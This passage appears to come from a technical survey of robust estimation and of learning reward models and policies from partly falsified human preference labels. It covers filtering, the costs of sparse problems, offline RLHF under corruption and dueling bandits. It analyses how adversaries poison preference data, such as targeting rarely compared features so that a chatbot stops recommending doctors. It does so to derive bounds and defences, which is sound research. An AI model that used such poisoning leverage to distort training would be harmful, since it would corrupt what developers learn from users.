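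The usual approach is filtering, which relies on the fact that false readings can't move the mean far without also stretching the data. If 1% of raters sit at a distance D from the true centre, all in the same direction, they move the mean by 0.01D and increase the variance in that direction by about 0.01D². To move the mean by 0.1, they must sit 10 standard deviations away, and this doubles the variance from 1 to 2. A filter works as follows:

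1. Find the direction in which the readings vary most, which is a fast standard calculation.
2. If the variance in that direction is close to what honest data would produce, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, remove readings that lie far out in that direction and start again.

Filtering along one direction at a time leaves an error of order ε√log(1/ε), which is about twice ε when ε is 1%. Smaller shifts barely change the variance, and a stricter filter would discard too many uncorrupted readings. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination*, remove the √log(1/ε) factor by filtering along many directions at once. Their method reaches an error of order ε with about d/ε² readings, ignoring logarithmic factors, and takes little longer than reading through the data. For this problem, a developer can therefore have fast computation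 with almost no extra data.

The error depends on what the adversary can do and what the developer knows about the honest data. If the adversary can inspect all the honest readings and replace some of them, the best possible error is still of order ε, but there is evidence that no polynomial-time method can do better than ε√log(1/ε). If the developer knows only the covariance of the honest data, and not that they are normal, polynomial-time methods guarantee an error of order √ε, which is 0.1 instead of 0.01 when ε is 1%. Hopkins and Li (2019), in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?*, give evidence that it may be impossible to improve on current methods efficiently in several natural settings where better accuracy is possible in principle. They show that several natural ways of improving current methods would also solve a graph problem that computer scientists suspect is hard.

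### Sparse problems

Requiring fast computation appears to be a much greater handicap when the developer is looking for a few changes among many quantities. Suppose a developer tracks people's average preferences on d = 10,000 features of answers and believes that at most k = 20 have changed since last year, without knowing which. If all the data are honest, the developer can average the readings for each feature and keep only the features whose averages have clearly moved. This method is fast, and because so few features have changed, it needs a number of readings roughly proportional to k instead of d.

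In principle, a robust method can benefit nearly as much. According to *Robust Sparse Estimation Tasks in High Dimensions* (2017), about k log d/ε² readings are enough to reach an error of order ε despite contamination. But the methods that achieve this essentially search through every possible set of 20 features, and there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ such sets. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination*, give a polynomial-time method that reaches the same accuracy, but it needs about k² log d/ε² readings. With ε = 5%, and again leaving out constants, the requirements are:

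| Method | Readings needed | Fast? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore sparsity (d/ε²) | 4,000,000 | Yes |
| Search all sets of 20 features (k log d/ε²) | 74,000 | No |
| Fast sparse method (k² log d/ε²) | 1,500,000 | Yes |

The fast sparse method needs k times as many readings as the exhaustive search, which is 20 times as many here. The developer has to collect the extra readings before knowing whether anyone is cheating, so they are part of the premium. This increase is much larger than the 5% or 57% that robust estimators add for a single average.

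The outliers are hard to find. False readings that shift only a few features increase the variance in a direction involving only those features. A filter that checks all directions needs enough data to estimate the variance in each, but restricting it to sparse directions requires finding the one with the most variance, which is computationally hard. The problem appears even harder when the developer doesn't know the covariance of the honest data. *Robust Sparse Mean Estimation via Sum of Squares* (2022) proves that a large class of fast methods then needs about k⁴ readings, even to reach an error of order √ε.

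Nobody has proved that every fast method needs k² readings, but two kinds of evidence suggest it. One concerns statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) proves that efficient algorithms of this kind need nearly k² readings. This evidence is not decisive, because such bounds are sometimes too pessimistic, as Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Dimensional Statistics*. In one problem, finding a pattern in a four-way table of size p, the bound requires about p³ samples (a million when p = 100), but a fast method outside this class needs only about p² (ten thousand).

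The other kind of evidence is a reduction, which shows that a fast method for one problem would also solve another that is believed to be hard. *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* (2020) gives a reduction for robust sparse estimation, based on variants of the planted clique problem. In that problem, a computer must find a hidden group in a random network of N points, where every pair within the group has been linked. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of work have produced no polynomial-time algorithm for groups much smaller than √N. Cryptographers trust the assumption that this is hard enough to build on it, as in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026). But even long-standing assumptions about hardness may be false. In 2026 OpenAI announced that its models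 had disproved a different one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and independent researchers began examining the result, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026).

### Not knowing how much of the data is false

A developer rarely knows ε and can't determine it from ratings alone, because the adversary's ratings may look just like honest ones. For instance, the 65.7% of votes for A could all have come from honest raters.

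Not knowing ε usually doesn't matter for the estimate itself. Neither the ordinary median nor Tukey's median uses ε, yet both reach the best possible rate. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) describes a more general method that runs a tournament between candidate values. For each pair of candidates, the method takes the set of possible readings that are more likely under the first than under the second, and checks which candidate better predicts the share of the data in that set. The candidate that wins the most contests becomes the estimate. One false reading among n changes a share by at most 1/n, so it has little effect on any contest.

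Liu and Gao find that, when estimating the height of a distribution, a developer who knows either ε or the smoothness of the honest distribution loses only a logarithmic factor by not knowing the other. If the developer knows neither and the adversary can choose any distribution, no method can guarantee a rate that adjusts to ε and the smoothness.

Uncertainty about ε does far more harm to error bars. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, consider normal scores with a standard deviation of 1. If the developer knows ε, the following interval around the median contains the true average at least 95% of the time, provided ε is small and n is large:

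median ± 2.57 × (1.36/√n + ε)

With 10,000 scores and 1% contamination, this is about ±0.06. If ε is unknown, the shortest interval that remains valid has a length of order

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))

Even if every score is honest, the first term remains, because the developer can't rule out contamination. Halving it means raising n to the fourth power. A developer with 10,000 scores would need 10¹⁶, whereas 40,000 would be enough if the developer knew the data were clean.

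In practice, it is better to assume an upper limit for ε and treat it as the true value. For 10,000 honest scores and contamination of up to 5%, Luo and Gao's adaptive interval is about ±0.62, while the simpler formula with ε = 5% gives ±0.16. The simpler interval never becomes narrower than ±0.13 however many scores the developer collects, but the adaptive interval would need an impossibly large dataset to become narrower than the simpler one. Both are invalid if more than 5% of the scores are false, so the developer needs outside evidence for the limit, such as an audit of a random sample of accounts.

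The problem also arises with data other than normal scores and with weaker adversaries. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) finds a similar difference between known and unknown ε for counts of yes-or-no answers. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) studies an adversary who can shift readings but can't control the random noise in them. When the developer doesn't know the size of that noise, the interval's width can't shrink faster than n^(−1/8), so halving its width takes at least 256 times as much data.

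With many dimensions, computing a valid region is also hard. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) give evidence that the number of readings a fast method needs grows like a power of the number of dimensions, d, and that halving the region's width multiplies the exponent by about four. A developer can therefore estimate a hundred averages quickly and accurately without knowing ε, but can't establish how accurate those estimates are without many more readings or much more computing time.

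## Learning a reward function from comparisons, some of them false

When raters choose between two answers instead of giving scores, a false label can't stand out the way an extreme score does. How much lasting harm false labels do depends on whether they are random or deliberate, and on how many honest raters have compared similar answers.

### Random flips

Suppose chance reverses each label with probability η, whichever answer the rater chose. If a share p of honest raters prefer A, the share of labels for A is

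q = (1 − 2η)p + η

When p is 70% and η is 0.2, q is 62%. A developer who knows η can recover p by computing (q − η)/(1 − 2η), so the flips leave no bias. But dividing by 1 − 2η magnifies the random error in q. In a near-even comparison, each label carries (1 − 2η)² as much information as an honest one, so the developer needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many when η is 0.1, 2.8 times when it is 0.2, and 25 times when it is 0.4. Lopsided comparisons require an even larger increase. With η at 0.2, a comparison that honest raters would split 95 to 5 needs about ten times as many labels, because the flips add a lot of noise to a question that had very little.

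The correction works only if the developer knows η. If 70% of labels favour A, the true share could be 70% with no flips or 75% with a flip rate of 10%. As long as η is below one half, a developer who ignores the flips will still rank the two answers correctly given enough labels, but will underestimate the difference in their rewards. In the 62% case, the fitted reward difference is 0.49 instead of 0.85.

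Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, extended this calculation to whole reward models. In their setting, a program deliberately flips each label with a known probability η, so that no single label reveals what the rater thinks. The developer codes a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as 0, replaces each label with (label − η)/(1 − 2η), and fits the Bradley–Terry model as usual. With η at 0.2, a vote for A counts as 1.33 and a vote for B as −0.33. The random error is about 1/(1 − 2η) times what it would be with unflipped labels, and it still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This factor matches a known lower bound, so a better method could improve on it only by a constant.

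### Deliberate flips

Suppose that 70% of honest raters prefer A, and an adversary replaces 5% of the votes, picked at random, with votes for B. A's share falls by 3.5 percentage points, to 66.5%. With 171 votes, the standard error is also 3.5 points, so the attack does no more harm than ordinary sampling noise. With 10,000 votes, the standard error is 0.46 points, and the shift is more than seven times as large. Collecting more votes then hardly helps, as with the error floor for normally distributed scores. If the same 5% had been random flips at a known rate, the developer could have corrected the bias completely and kept the same precision by collecting 28% more votes.

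An adversary who can read the votes before changing them does more damage, because it can target votes for A. It can cut A's share from 70% to 65% by changing five votes in every hundred from A to B. Most of the theory assumes this stronger adversary.

Correcting for random flips can also magnify an attack. Suppose intentional flips have reduced A's share from 70% to 62%, and the adversary then replaces 5% of the flipped labels with votes for B. The share drops to 58.9%, which the correction raises to 64.8%, 5.2 points below the original 70%. If the adversary acts before the flips, the corrected share is 66.5%, only 3.5 points below. Zhou and colleagues find the same pattern in their bounds for whole reward models, where the error from the attack grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η) if the adversary acts last. A developer who adds noise for privacy therefore has more reason to protect the labels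 afterwards.

### Where a false label has leverage

Huber's estimator limits the influence of outlying scores, but it doesn't help with votes, because no vote is an outlier. In the example, nearly a third of honest raters vote for B, so a false vote for B looks the same as an honest one.

An attacker's leverage comes from the choice of which comparisons to vote on. In the theory, a list of d numbers called features describes each answer, such as its length or whether it cites a source. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the developer learns the weights. When the developer fits the Bradley–Terry model, each label pulls on the weights by

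(label − predicted probability of a vote for A) × (features of A − features of B)

The first bracket lies between −1 and 1, whatever the rater does. The second depends on the pair of answers. How far the weights move also depends on how many honest labels push them the other way, and a rarely compared feature has few of them.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons, and only 100 of them compare an answer that recommends seeing a doctor with one that does not. Honest raters prefer the recommendation 70% of the time. An adversary controls 50 labels, or 0.5% of the total. If these are spread evenly across the dataset, they lower that 70% figure by about a third of a percentage point. If the adversary can place all 50 among the 100 relevant comparisons, the figure drops to 35%, and the chatbot learns to avoid recommending a doctor.

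Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no method can rule out this kind of attack. They study a learner that chooses actions using a fixed set of records, each showing the reward that some action earned. If the records cover d unrelated options, at least one option gets no more than 1/d of them. An adversary who can falsify a share ε of all the records, and uses that whole share on this option, can shift its average reward by about dε. The learner then can't tell whether the option is better than the others or only looks better because of the false records, so it will choose wrongly in one of these two cases. Every method therefore loses an amount of order dε in the worst case, even if the designer decided how to collect the data. The proof uses only false rewards, but comparisons are at least as hard to learn from as direct rewards,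 so Zhou and colleagues apply it to preference labels too.

This result is much worse than the one for estimating a hundred averages at once, where the error did not grow with the number of averages. In that problem every rater scored all hundred answers, so honest raters greatly outnumbered false ones on each answer. Here each record gives information about only one option, so with 100 options and 1% false records, the adversary can supply every record on one of them.

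The developer can reduce the adversary's leverage by comparing rare features more often. In the doctor example, if the developer devotes 1,000 of the 10,000 comparisons to the recommendation instead of 100, the adversary's 50 labels are only 5% of the relevant ones, and the share who prefer the recommendation falls only to 66.5%. Everything else gets 9% fewer labels, which increases its standard errors by about 5%. But the developer can't do this for every feature at once, because if 100 features matter equally, each gets at most 1% of the labels.

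Reward models built on language models typically use thousands of features, so dε can exceed 1 even if only one label in a thousand is false. The bound then places no limit on the damage an adversary can do. But real features overlap, and honest labels on one kind of answer also inform the scores of other kinds, which should make the worst case less common.

### Learning a policy from corrupted comparisons

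Much of the theory on false comparisons is about how the damage they do depends on coverage, which is how well the collected comparisons span the behaviours that a learned policy might choose. The theory is called offline because the developer works from a fixed dataset and can't ask new questions. The damage is measured by the suboptimality gap, which is the average reward of a target policy, usually the best one, minus that of the learned policy.

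Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, were the first to prove such guarantees for RLHF. Their adversary reads the dataset and rewrites up to a share ε of its records, including both the labels and the behaviours that raters compared. They reduce the problem to corrupted offline reinforcement learning from direct rewards, for which Zhang and colleagues had already developed a method. The general procedure has three steps:

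1. Estimate the reward weights with a fit that resists false records.
2. Collect all the weights that explain the data nearly as well.
3. Use a robust offline method to find a policy that does well even under the least favourable of these weights.

The robust fit in step 1 is a trimmed likelihood. It drops the share ε of records that the current model fits worst, refits the model, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Trimming biases the estimate when all the votes are honest. If 70 of 100 honest raters choose A and the method drops the five worst-fitting votes, it drops votes for B, and A's share rises to 70 out of 95, or 73.7%. More votes would not remove this error. If 5% of the votes are false and all go to B, trimming cancels out the attack and restores A's share to 70%. If the same 5% go to A, trimming increases the error and gives A 75.3%.

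A developer who faces only false labels can avoid this loss of efficiency. Zhou and colleagues show that when the adversary can't alter the answers being compared, the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit has an error of order ε under good coverage, without any trimming.

Mandal and colleagues' guarantee depends on which of three conditions the data meet. One is uniform coverage, which means that the comparisons vary substantially along every combination of features. The gap is then of order ε^(1−o(1)), which is nearly proportional to ε. The o(1) term accounts for an extra factor of e^√log(1/ε). When 1% of the records are false (ε = 0.01), this factor is about 8.6 and raises the gap from about 0.01 to 0.086, leaving out constants and the number of features.

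Uniform coverage is a strong requirement, because the dataset needs many comparisons of answers that no sensible policy would give. A weaker condition limits the relative condition number, which measures how much more strongly any combination of features is represented in the target policy's answers than in the data. In the simplest case, where each answer is its own feature, it is the largest ratio between how often the policy gives an answer and how often that answer appears in the data. An answer that the policy gives half the time and that makes up 1% of the data has a ratio of 50. Under this condition the gap is of order ε^(1/4), which with 1% false records is about 0.32, or nearly a third of the range if rewards run from 0 to 1.

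The fourth root comes from how the method searches for the least favourable weights. The direction of each adjustment depends on how the best achievable reward changes with the weights, but the robust offline method only estimates that reward, with an error of order √ε, or about 0.1. The search therefore estimates the slope by changing the weights by a small step and dividing the change in estimated reward by the step size. A short step magnifies the 0.1 error, while a long one makes the slope estimate less accurate because the slope can change along the step. The best compromise is a step of about √0.1, which leaves an error of about 0.32.

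Mandal and colleagues avoid this loss under a third condition, on the generalised coverage ratio. They build a robust offline method that also returns the average features of the policy it finds, which give the slope directly. The gap is then of order √ε, or about 0.1. Neither this condition nor a limit on the relative condition number implies the other.

Direct preference optimisation does nothing to avoid answers that the data barely cover, so its guarantee requires the data to cover every policy that training might produce. In *SquareχPO*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a stronger penalty for straying from the starting model, and need the data to cover only the target policy. They also replace the usual logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. If the model gives A a 99.9% chance and the rater picks B, the logarithmic loss is 6.9,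 and it would grow without limit as the model became more confident in A, while the squared loss never exceeds 1. With this change they prove guarantees against false labels for neural networks as well as for weighted sums of features.

### What poor coverage costs when the data are honest

Zhang and colleagues show that without full coverage, a learner can't be both accurate on honest data and safe against an attack unless it knows which situation it is in. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 records has 100 on a rare option, all with a reward of 1, and 9,900 on a common option, with an average reward of 0.5. If the data are honest, the rare option is better by 0.5. But an adversary who controls 1% of the records could have faked all 100, and the rare option's true reward could be 0. A learner that always finds the best option in honest data must choose the rare one, which loses 0.5 under this attack.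 A learner that chooses the common option to guard against 1% contamination loses 0.5 if the data are honest. More data in the same proportions would not help, but a learner that could still collect data would try the rare option more often.

Here, resistance to manipulation reduces the learner's final accuracy rather than requiring extra labels. This dilemma doesn't arise under uniform coverage, where Zhang and colleagues give a guarantee for a method that doesn't need to know ε.

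When coverage is partial, the method applies pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty from each option's estimated reward, with larger penalties for options that are rare in the data. The part of the penalty that reflects random error shrinks as data accumulate, but the part that allows for contamination remains. For an option that makes up a share ν of the data, the remaining part is of order √(ε/ν), so if the developer plans for 1% contamination (ε = 0.01), an option with 10% of the data has a permanent penalty of about 0.32. Even if every record is honest, the learner will choose such an option only if its estimated reward exceeds that of a well-covered rival by roughly that much.

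Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a developer with honest labels doesn't need pessimism. They count the usual penalty for departing from the starting model as part of the policy's score. The developer can then act directly on the best-fitting reward model and needs only about twice as many labels to halve the gap, provided the data cover the target policy. Earlier methods that used ordinary pessimism reached the same rate, so pessimism about random error doesn't slow learning much. Pessimism about contamination, however, can permanently rule out good answers.

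### Several agents with different preferences

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several agents that act in the same environment, such as autonomous vehicles. Each comparison has one label per agent, showing which of two joint histories that agent prefers. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The Nash gap is the sum of what each agent could gain by such a change.

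Under uniform coverage, the gap is again of order ε^(1−o(1)), multiplied by the number of agents. The weaker assumption, unilateral coverage, requires the data to cover one equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single agent. Covering only the equilibrium would not be enough, even with honest data, because the learner could not tell whether an agent would gain by deviating. Under unilateral coverage, the gap is of order √ε, again multiplied by the number of agents. Nika and colleagues avoid the fourth root by estimating the slope from robust averages of the features in the dataset.

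Both methods take far too long to run because they search every combination of policies. For a more practical version, Nika and colleagues replace the Nash equilibrium with a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which agents may coordinate through a shared random signal and no agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the joint plan. Under unilateral coverage, the gap stays at order √ε and the running time is quasi-polynomial, which is slightly worse than polynomial. They report no experiments.

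### Which losses are unavoidable

The table leaves out constants, the number of features and the number of agents.

| Result | What the adversary can alter | What the data cover | Order of the gap | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Labels | All feature combinations | ε | 0.01 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Labels | Target policy | √ε | 0.1 |
| Mandal and colleagues | Labels and behaviours | All feature combinations | ε^(1−o(1)) | 0.01 (0.086 with the hidden factor) |
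| Mandal and colleagues | Labels and behaviours | Target policy (relative condition number) | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |
| Mandal and colleagues | Labels and behaviours | Target policy (generalised coverage ratio) | √ε | 0.1 |
| Nika and colleagues | Labels and behaviours | All feature combinations | ε^(1−o(1)) | 0.01 (more with the hidden factor) |
| Nika and colleagues | Labels and behaviours | An equilibrium and single departures from it | √ε | 0.1 |

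The proven lower bound grows in proportion to ε. Under uniform coverage, the best methods match or nearly match it, so no future method can improve much on their dependence on ε. Their dependence on the number of features also matches the lower bound if the data are spread as evenly as possible.

The fourth root probably comes from the method rather than the problem. Zhou and colleagues reach √ε under a similar coverage condition, although their adversary can't alter the answers. The amount of data required by Mandal and colleagues' fourth-root theorem also looks like an artifact of the proof. It grows as d⁵/ε³, which for ten features and 1% false records is 10¹¹ comparisons before constants.

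Proofs in this field have previously overstated how many labels a method needs. One version of direct preference optimisation corrects for randomly flipped labels. An earlier analysis of it guaranteed only that the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving the error would take 16 times as many. Zhou and colleagues proved that the error of essentially the same method shrinks with the square root, so four times as many are enough.

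Proofs can also understate costs. Zhou and colleagues found that an error in Mandal and colleagues' original proof had hidden a factor that grows exponentially with the largest reward difference. The current version of the theorem includes an exponential factor, as do nearly all these bounds. The factor arises because small changes in the votes shift the fitted reward difference more when raters are nearly unanimous. If A's share falls from 50% to 49%, the fitted difference changes by 0.04, but if it falls from 95% to 94%, the difference changes by 0.19.

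Nobody knows whether √ε is the best possible under partial coverage, but Zhang and colleagues' penalty suggests room for improvement. When options are unrelated, a penalty of ε/ν is enough, which for an option with 10% of the data and 1% contamination is 0.1 instead of 0.32. But when features overlap and coverage is poor, the corresponding penalty becomes far too large. In a simulation with three features and a million records, neither version stayed close to the largest error an adversary could cause.

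Nika and colleagues also leave the question open, and the answer affects how carefully a developer has to vet raters. Ignoring constants, a learner can guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 with up to 10% false labels if the gap is proportional to ε, 1% if it grows as √ε, and only 0.01% if it grows as ε^(1/4).

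## Learning while acting when some answers are false

Unlike a learner with a fixed dataset, a chatbot that collects votes while serving people can gather more votes on a rarely compared feature. To do so, it must show some people unfamiliar answers, which may be worse than its usual ones. Researchers study this trade-off with bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and gets feedback only on the ones it chose.

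### Dueling bandits

In a dueling bandit, the feedback is a comparison between two options. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, add an adversary. Applied to a chatbot, each round goes as follows:

1. A question arrives, and the learner picks two answers to it.
2. A rater prefers one of them, with a probability that depends on the difference in reward, as in the Bradley–Terry model.
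3. The adversary sees both answers and the rater's true preference, and decides whether to reverse the vote.
4. The learner sees the resulting vote but not whether it is genuine.

The adversary can reverse at most C votes over T rounds, where C is called the corruption budget. As in the offline theory, each answer's reward is a weighted sum of d features, and the learner must estimate the weights.

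Regret adds up how far both answers fall short of the best one available. If the best answer has a reward of 1 and the learner shows answers worth 0.9 and 0.6, the round adds 0.5 to the regret. Showing the best answer twice would add no regret, but the learner wouldn't find out anything, so it has to give up some reward to learn.

### Giving uncertain comparisons less weight

A false vote does the most harm on a feature that few honest votes cover, and here the adversary can wait until such a feature comes up. Di and colleagues' algorithm therefore gives less weight to votes on pairs it knows little about. Before each vote, it calculates its uncertainty about the difference in reward between the two answers. When the answers differ in only one feature, this uncertainty is roughly 1/√N, where N is the number of full-weight votes on that feature so far. The new vote then gets the weight

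weight = min(1, h / uncertainty)

where h is a threshold. Suppose h is 0.02. A feature with 10,000 earlier votes has an uncertainty of 0.01, so the next vote on it counts in full. A feature with 100 earlier votes has an uncertainty of 0.1, so the next vote on it counts as a fifth of a vote.

With this rule, a vote's weight times its uncertainty never exceeds h. One false vote can therefore shift the fitted weights by at most h, measured relative to the learner's own uncertainty, and C false votes by at most hC. Up to a factor explained below, Di and colleagues set h to √d/C, so all the false votes together shift the fit by at most √d, about as much as the random error in honest votes.

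The learner fits the reward weights by maximum likelihood, with each vote weighted in this way. It then picks the pair of answers with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus a bonus proportional to its uncertainty about the difference between their rewards. The bonus makes the learner try answers that might be better than estimated. As the uncertainty shrinks, the learner settles on answers close to the best.

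The rule discounts honest votes on unfamiliar features as heavily as false ones, because the learner can't tell them apart. It also discounts more votes when the learner expects more false ones, because a larger C lowers the threshold.

Di and colleagues simulated 2,000 rounds with five features, 32 possible answers and 45 false votes. Their algorithm had lower regret than three earlier ones against attacks that ignored the learner's choices, and it also performed well against two attacks that used them. One of the most damaging attacks reversed only votes for the better answer. Honest raters sometimes pick the worse answer by chance, and the adversary saved its budget by leaving those votes alone.

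### The regret bound

If the learner knows C, Di and colleagues prove that its regret is at most of order

(d√T + dC)/κ

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term is the regret from learning, which remains even if every vote is honest. Spread over T rounds it is d/√T per round, which shrinks towards zero. The second term adds regret of order d for each false vote.

The factor κ is the smallest slope, over every pair of answers that could come up, of the curve that turns reward differences into probabilities. For the logistic curve, the slope is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a rater prefers A, so it is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair. If the largest possible reward difference is 2, raters split 88 to 12 on the most lopsided pair, and κ is about 0.105. If the largest difference is 4, κ is about 0.018, and dividing by κ multiplies the bound by 57. A small κ makes learning slow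 because lopsided comparisons carry little information.

Di and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For any algorithm, there is a problem on which its regret is at least of order (d√T + dC)/κ. To see where dC comes from, suppose there are ten possible answers, one better than the rest, and C is 1,000. Whenever the better answer appears in a comparison, the adversary makes the result look like a coin flip, until it has done this 1,000 times. In 2,500 rounds the learner shows 5,000 answers, so at most five of the ten can have appeared 1,000 times. If the better answer is among the others, every result so far has looked like a coin flip, and the learner cannot tell which answer is better. It has shown mostly inferior answers for 2,500 rounds, and the number of such rounds grows in proportion to dC.

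The lower bound uses a curve with the same slope κ throughout the range that matters. The logistic curve, by contrast, is steepest for evenly matched pairs, and a learner that is doing well mostly compares answers that are nearly equally good. Di and colleagues use this fact in a second algorithm to remove κ from the √T term. But κ stays in the term for false votes, because the adversary can save its reversals for pairs in which one answer is much better.

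### Choosing a tolerance

A developer seldom knows C, the number of votes an adversary will falsify. Di and colleagues therefore choose a tolerance, C̄, and run the algorithm as if C were equal to it. As long as C is no larger than C̄, the regret is at most of order (d√T + dC̄)/κ. A higher tolerance raises this bound even if no one attacks.

The table shows the two terms for d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, leaving out κ, constants and logarithms.

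| Tolerance (C̄) | Share of all votes | d√T | dC̄ | Average regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10,000 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.11 |

A tolerance of 1,000, which is √T, at most doubles the bound and leaves its order unchanged. A tolerance of 10,000 raises the leading term about tenfold, from 10,000 to 100,000, even if no vote is false.

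If C exceeds C̄, the guarantee no longer holds. The learner may still do well, but the only remaining bound on its total loss is the trivial one, the maximum loss per round times the number of rounds.

Here the learner can tolerate only one false vote in a thousand with little extra loss, and that share shrinks in longer runs. Over 100 million rounds, √T is 10,000, or one vote in ten thousand. An adversary who controls a fixed share ε of the votes has a budget of εT, so the second term becomes dεT, or dε per round. With ten features and 1% false votes, the loss is 0.1 per round for as long as the system runs. The offline theory has the same lower limit of dε, so choosing its own questions doesn't let a learner avoid this loss.

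A simpler problem shows how a tolerance slows learning when nobody cheats. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, consider K separate options, each of which gives a numerical reward between 0 and 1. The learner tries all remaining options equally often and drops one when its average reward falls behind the best by more than

2 × (√(log(2KT/δ)/N) + C̄/N)

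where N is the number of times it has tried each option and δ is the accepted chance of a mistake. The first part allows for random error and the second for false rewards.

Suppose there are ten options, T is 1,000,000, δ is 1%, and one option is worse than the best by 0.1. A learner with no tolerance for falsified rewards drops that option after about 8,600 tries, losing 860 units of reward in total. With a tolerance of 1,000, it needs about 38,000 tries and loses 3,800 units. No rewards are falsified in either case, but the tolerant learner keeps trying the inferior option because 1,000 units of falsified reward could still explain why it looks bad.

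*Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) simulated an algorithm designed to withstand an unknown amount of corruption. Without corruption, this algorithm also had higher regret than the ordinary algorithm it was based on. Once the corruption budget reached 180, the robust algorithm performed much better than the ordinary one.

### Why an efficient learner is easy to fool

No algorithm can avoid this loss of efficiency. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a learner that picks one option per round, from options described by d features, and sees a numerical reward. Suppose the learner's regret over T rounds is at most R on every problem without corruption. An adversary that changes the rewards by a total C of order R/d can then make the learner's regret grow in proportion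 to T. The best possible R is of order d√T, so a learner that comes close to this on honest data fails against some adversary once C reaches order √T.

The proof compares two problems that look the same to the learner. In this example, there are ten options, T = 1,000,000 and R = 10,000. In the honest problem, option 1 gives a reward of 1/4 and the other nine give 1/8. Each choice of an inferior option loses 1/8, so the learner can make at most 8R = 80,000 such choices on average. At least one of the nine, say option 2, is therefore chosen no more than about 8,900 times on average. With probability at least one half, the learner chooses option 2 fewer than 17,800 times.

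In the corrupted problem, option 2 is the best, with a true reward of 3/8, but the adversary lowers its reward to 1/8 whenever the learner tries it. The learner sees the same rewards as in the honest problem, so it tries option 2 just as rarely. Each false reward uses 1/4 of a unit of the adversary's budget, so 17,800 of them use about 4,400 units. In every other round the learner's regret is at least 1/8, which adds up to about 123,000, more than twelve times the regret it guarantees on honest data.

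An efficient learner soon stops trying options that look bad, so the adversary needs only a few lies to keep a good option looking bad. Trying option 2 more often would force the adversary to lie more often, but in the problem without lies, each extra try lowers the learner's expected reward by 1/8.

He and colleagues also give an algorithm that is optimal for this trade-off, up to logarithmic factors. For any R of at least order d√T, it keeps regret on honest data to order R and withstands a budget of order R/d. In the example, a developer who accepts regret of about 31,600 (T^0.75) instead of 10,000 can tolerate a budget of about 3,200 instead of 1,000. Each extra unit of tolerance adds about d units of regret on honest data. The result extends an earlier one for two dimensions in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which also proved that regret of order dC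 is unavoidable even when the learner knows C.

The developer can also let performance worsen gradually as C grows, instead of choosing a tolerance. For K separate options, Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that doesn't need C as an input and has regret of order √(KT) + KC². With ten options and a million rounds, that is about 3,200 if C is 0, 4,200 if C is 10, and 103,000 if C is 100. A learner with a fixed tolerance of 1,000 has regret of about 13,000 in all three cases. The gradual method is better if C is below about 32, and the fixed tolerance is better if C is between about 32 and 1,000. The C² term reaches the trivial bound when C is of order √T, as the impossibility result requires. Wang and colleagues prove that no algorithm with regret of order √T on honest data can have a corruption term that grows more slowly than C².

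### When the adversary has to commit first

So far the adversary has been what researchers call a strong adversary, which sees the learner's choice before deciding whether to lie. A weak adversary must decide how to falsify each option's reward before the learner chooses. The largest change it plans in each round counts against its budget, even if the learner picks another option.

The attack on option 2 then needs a much larger budget. If the learner chooses at random, the adversary doesn't know when option 2 will come up, so it has to plan a reduction of 1/4 in every round. Over a million rounds, that uses 250,000 units instead of 4,400. Wang and colleagues make the general point that a budget of order √T can be enough to ruin a learner if the adversary sees the learner's choices, but a weak adversary needs one of order T.

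Against a weak adversary, the developer doesn't need to choose a tolerance. Work by He and colleagues shows that combining their algorithm with an existing method for adapting to an unknown budget gives regret of order d√T + dC′, where C′ is the weak adversary's actual budget. If nobody cheats, C′ is zero and the extra regret disappears, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Di and colleagues note that this method doesn't work against a strong adversary.

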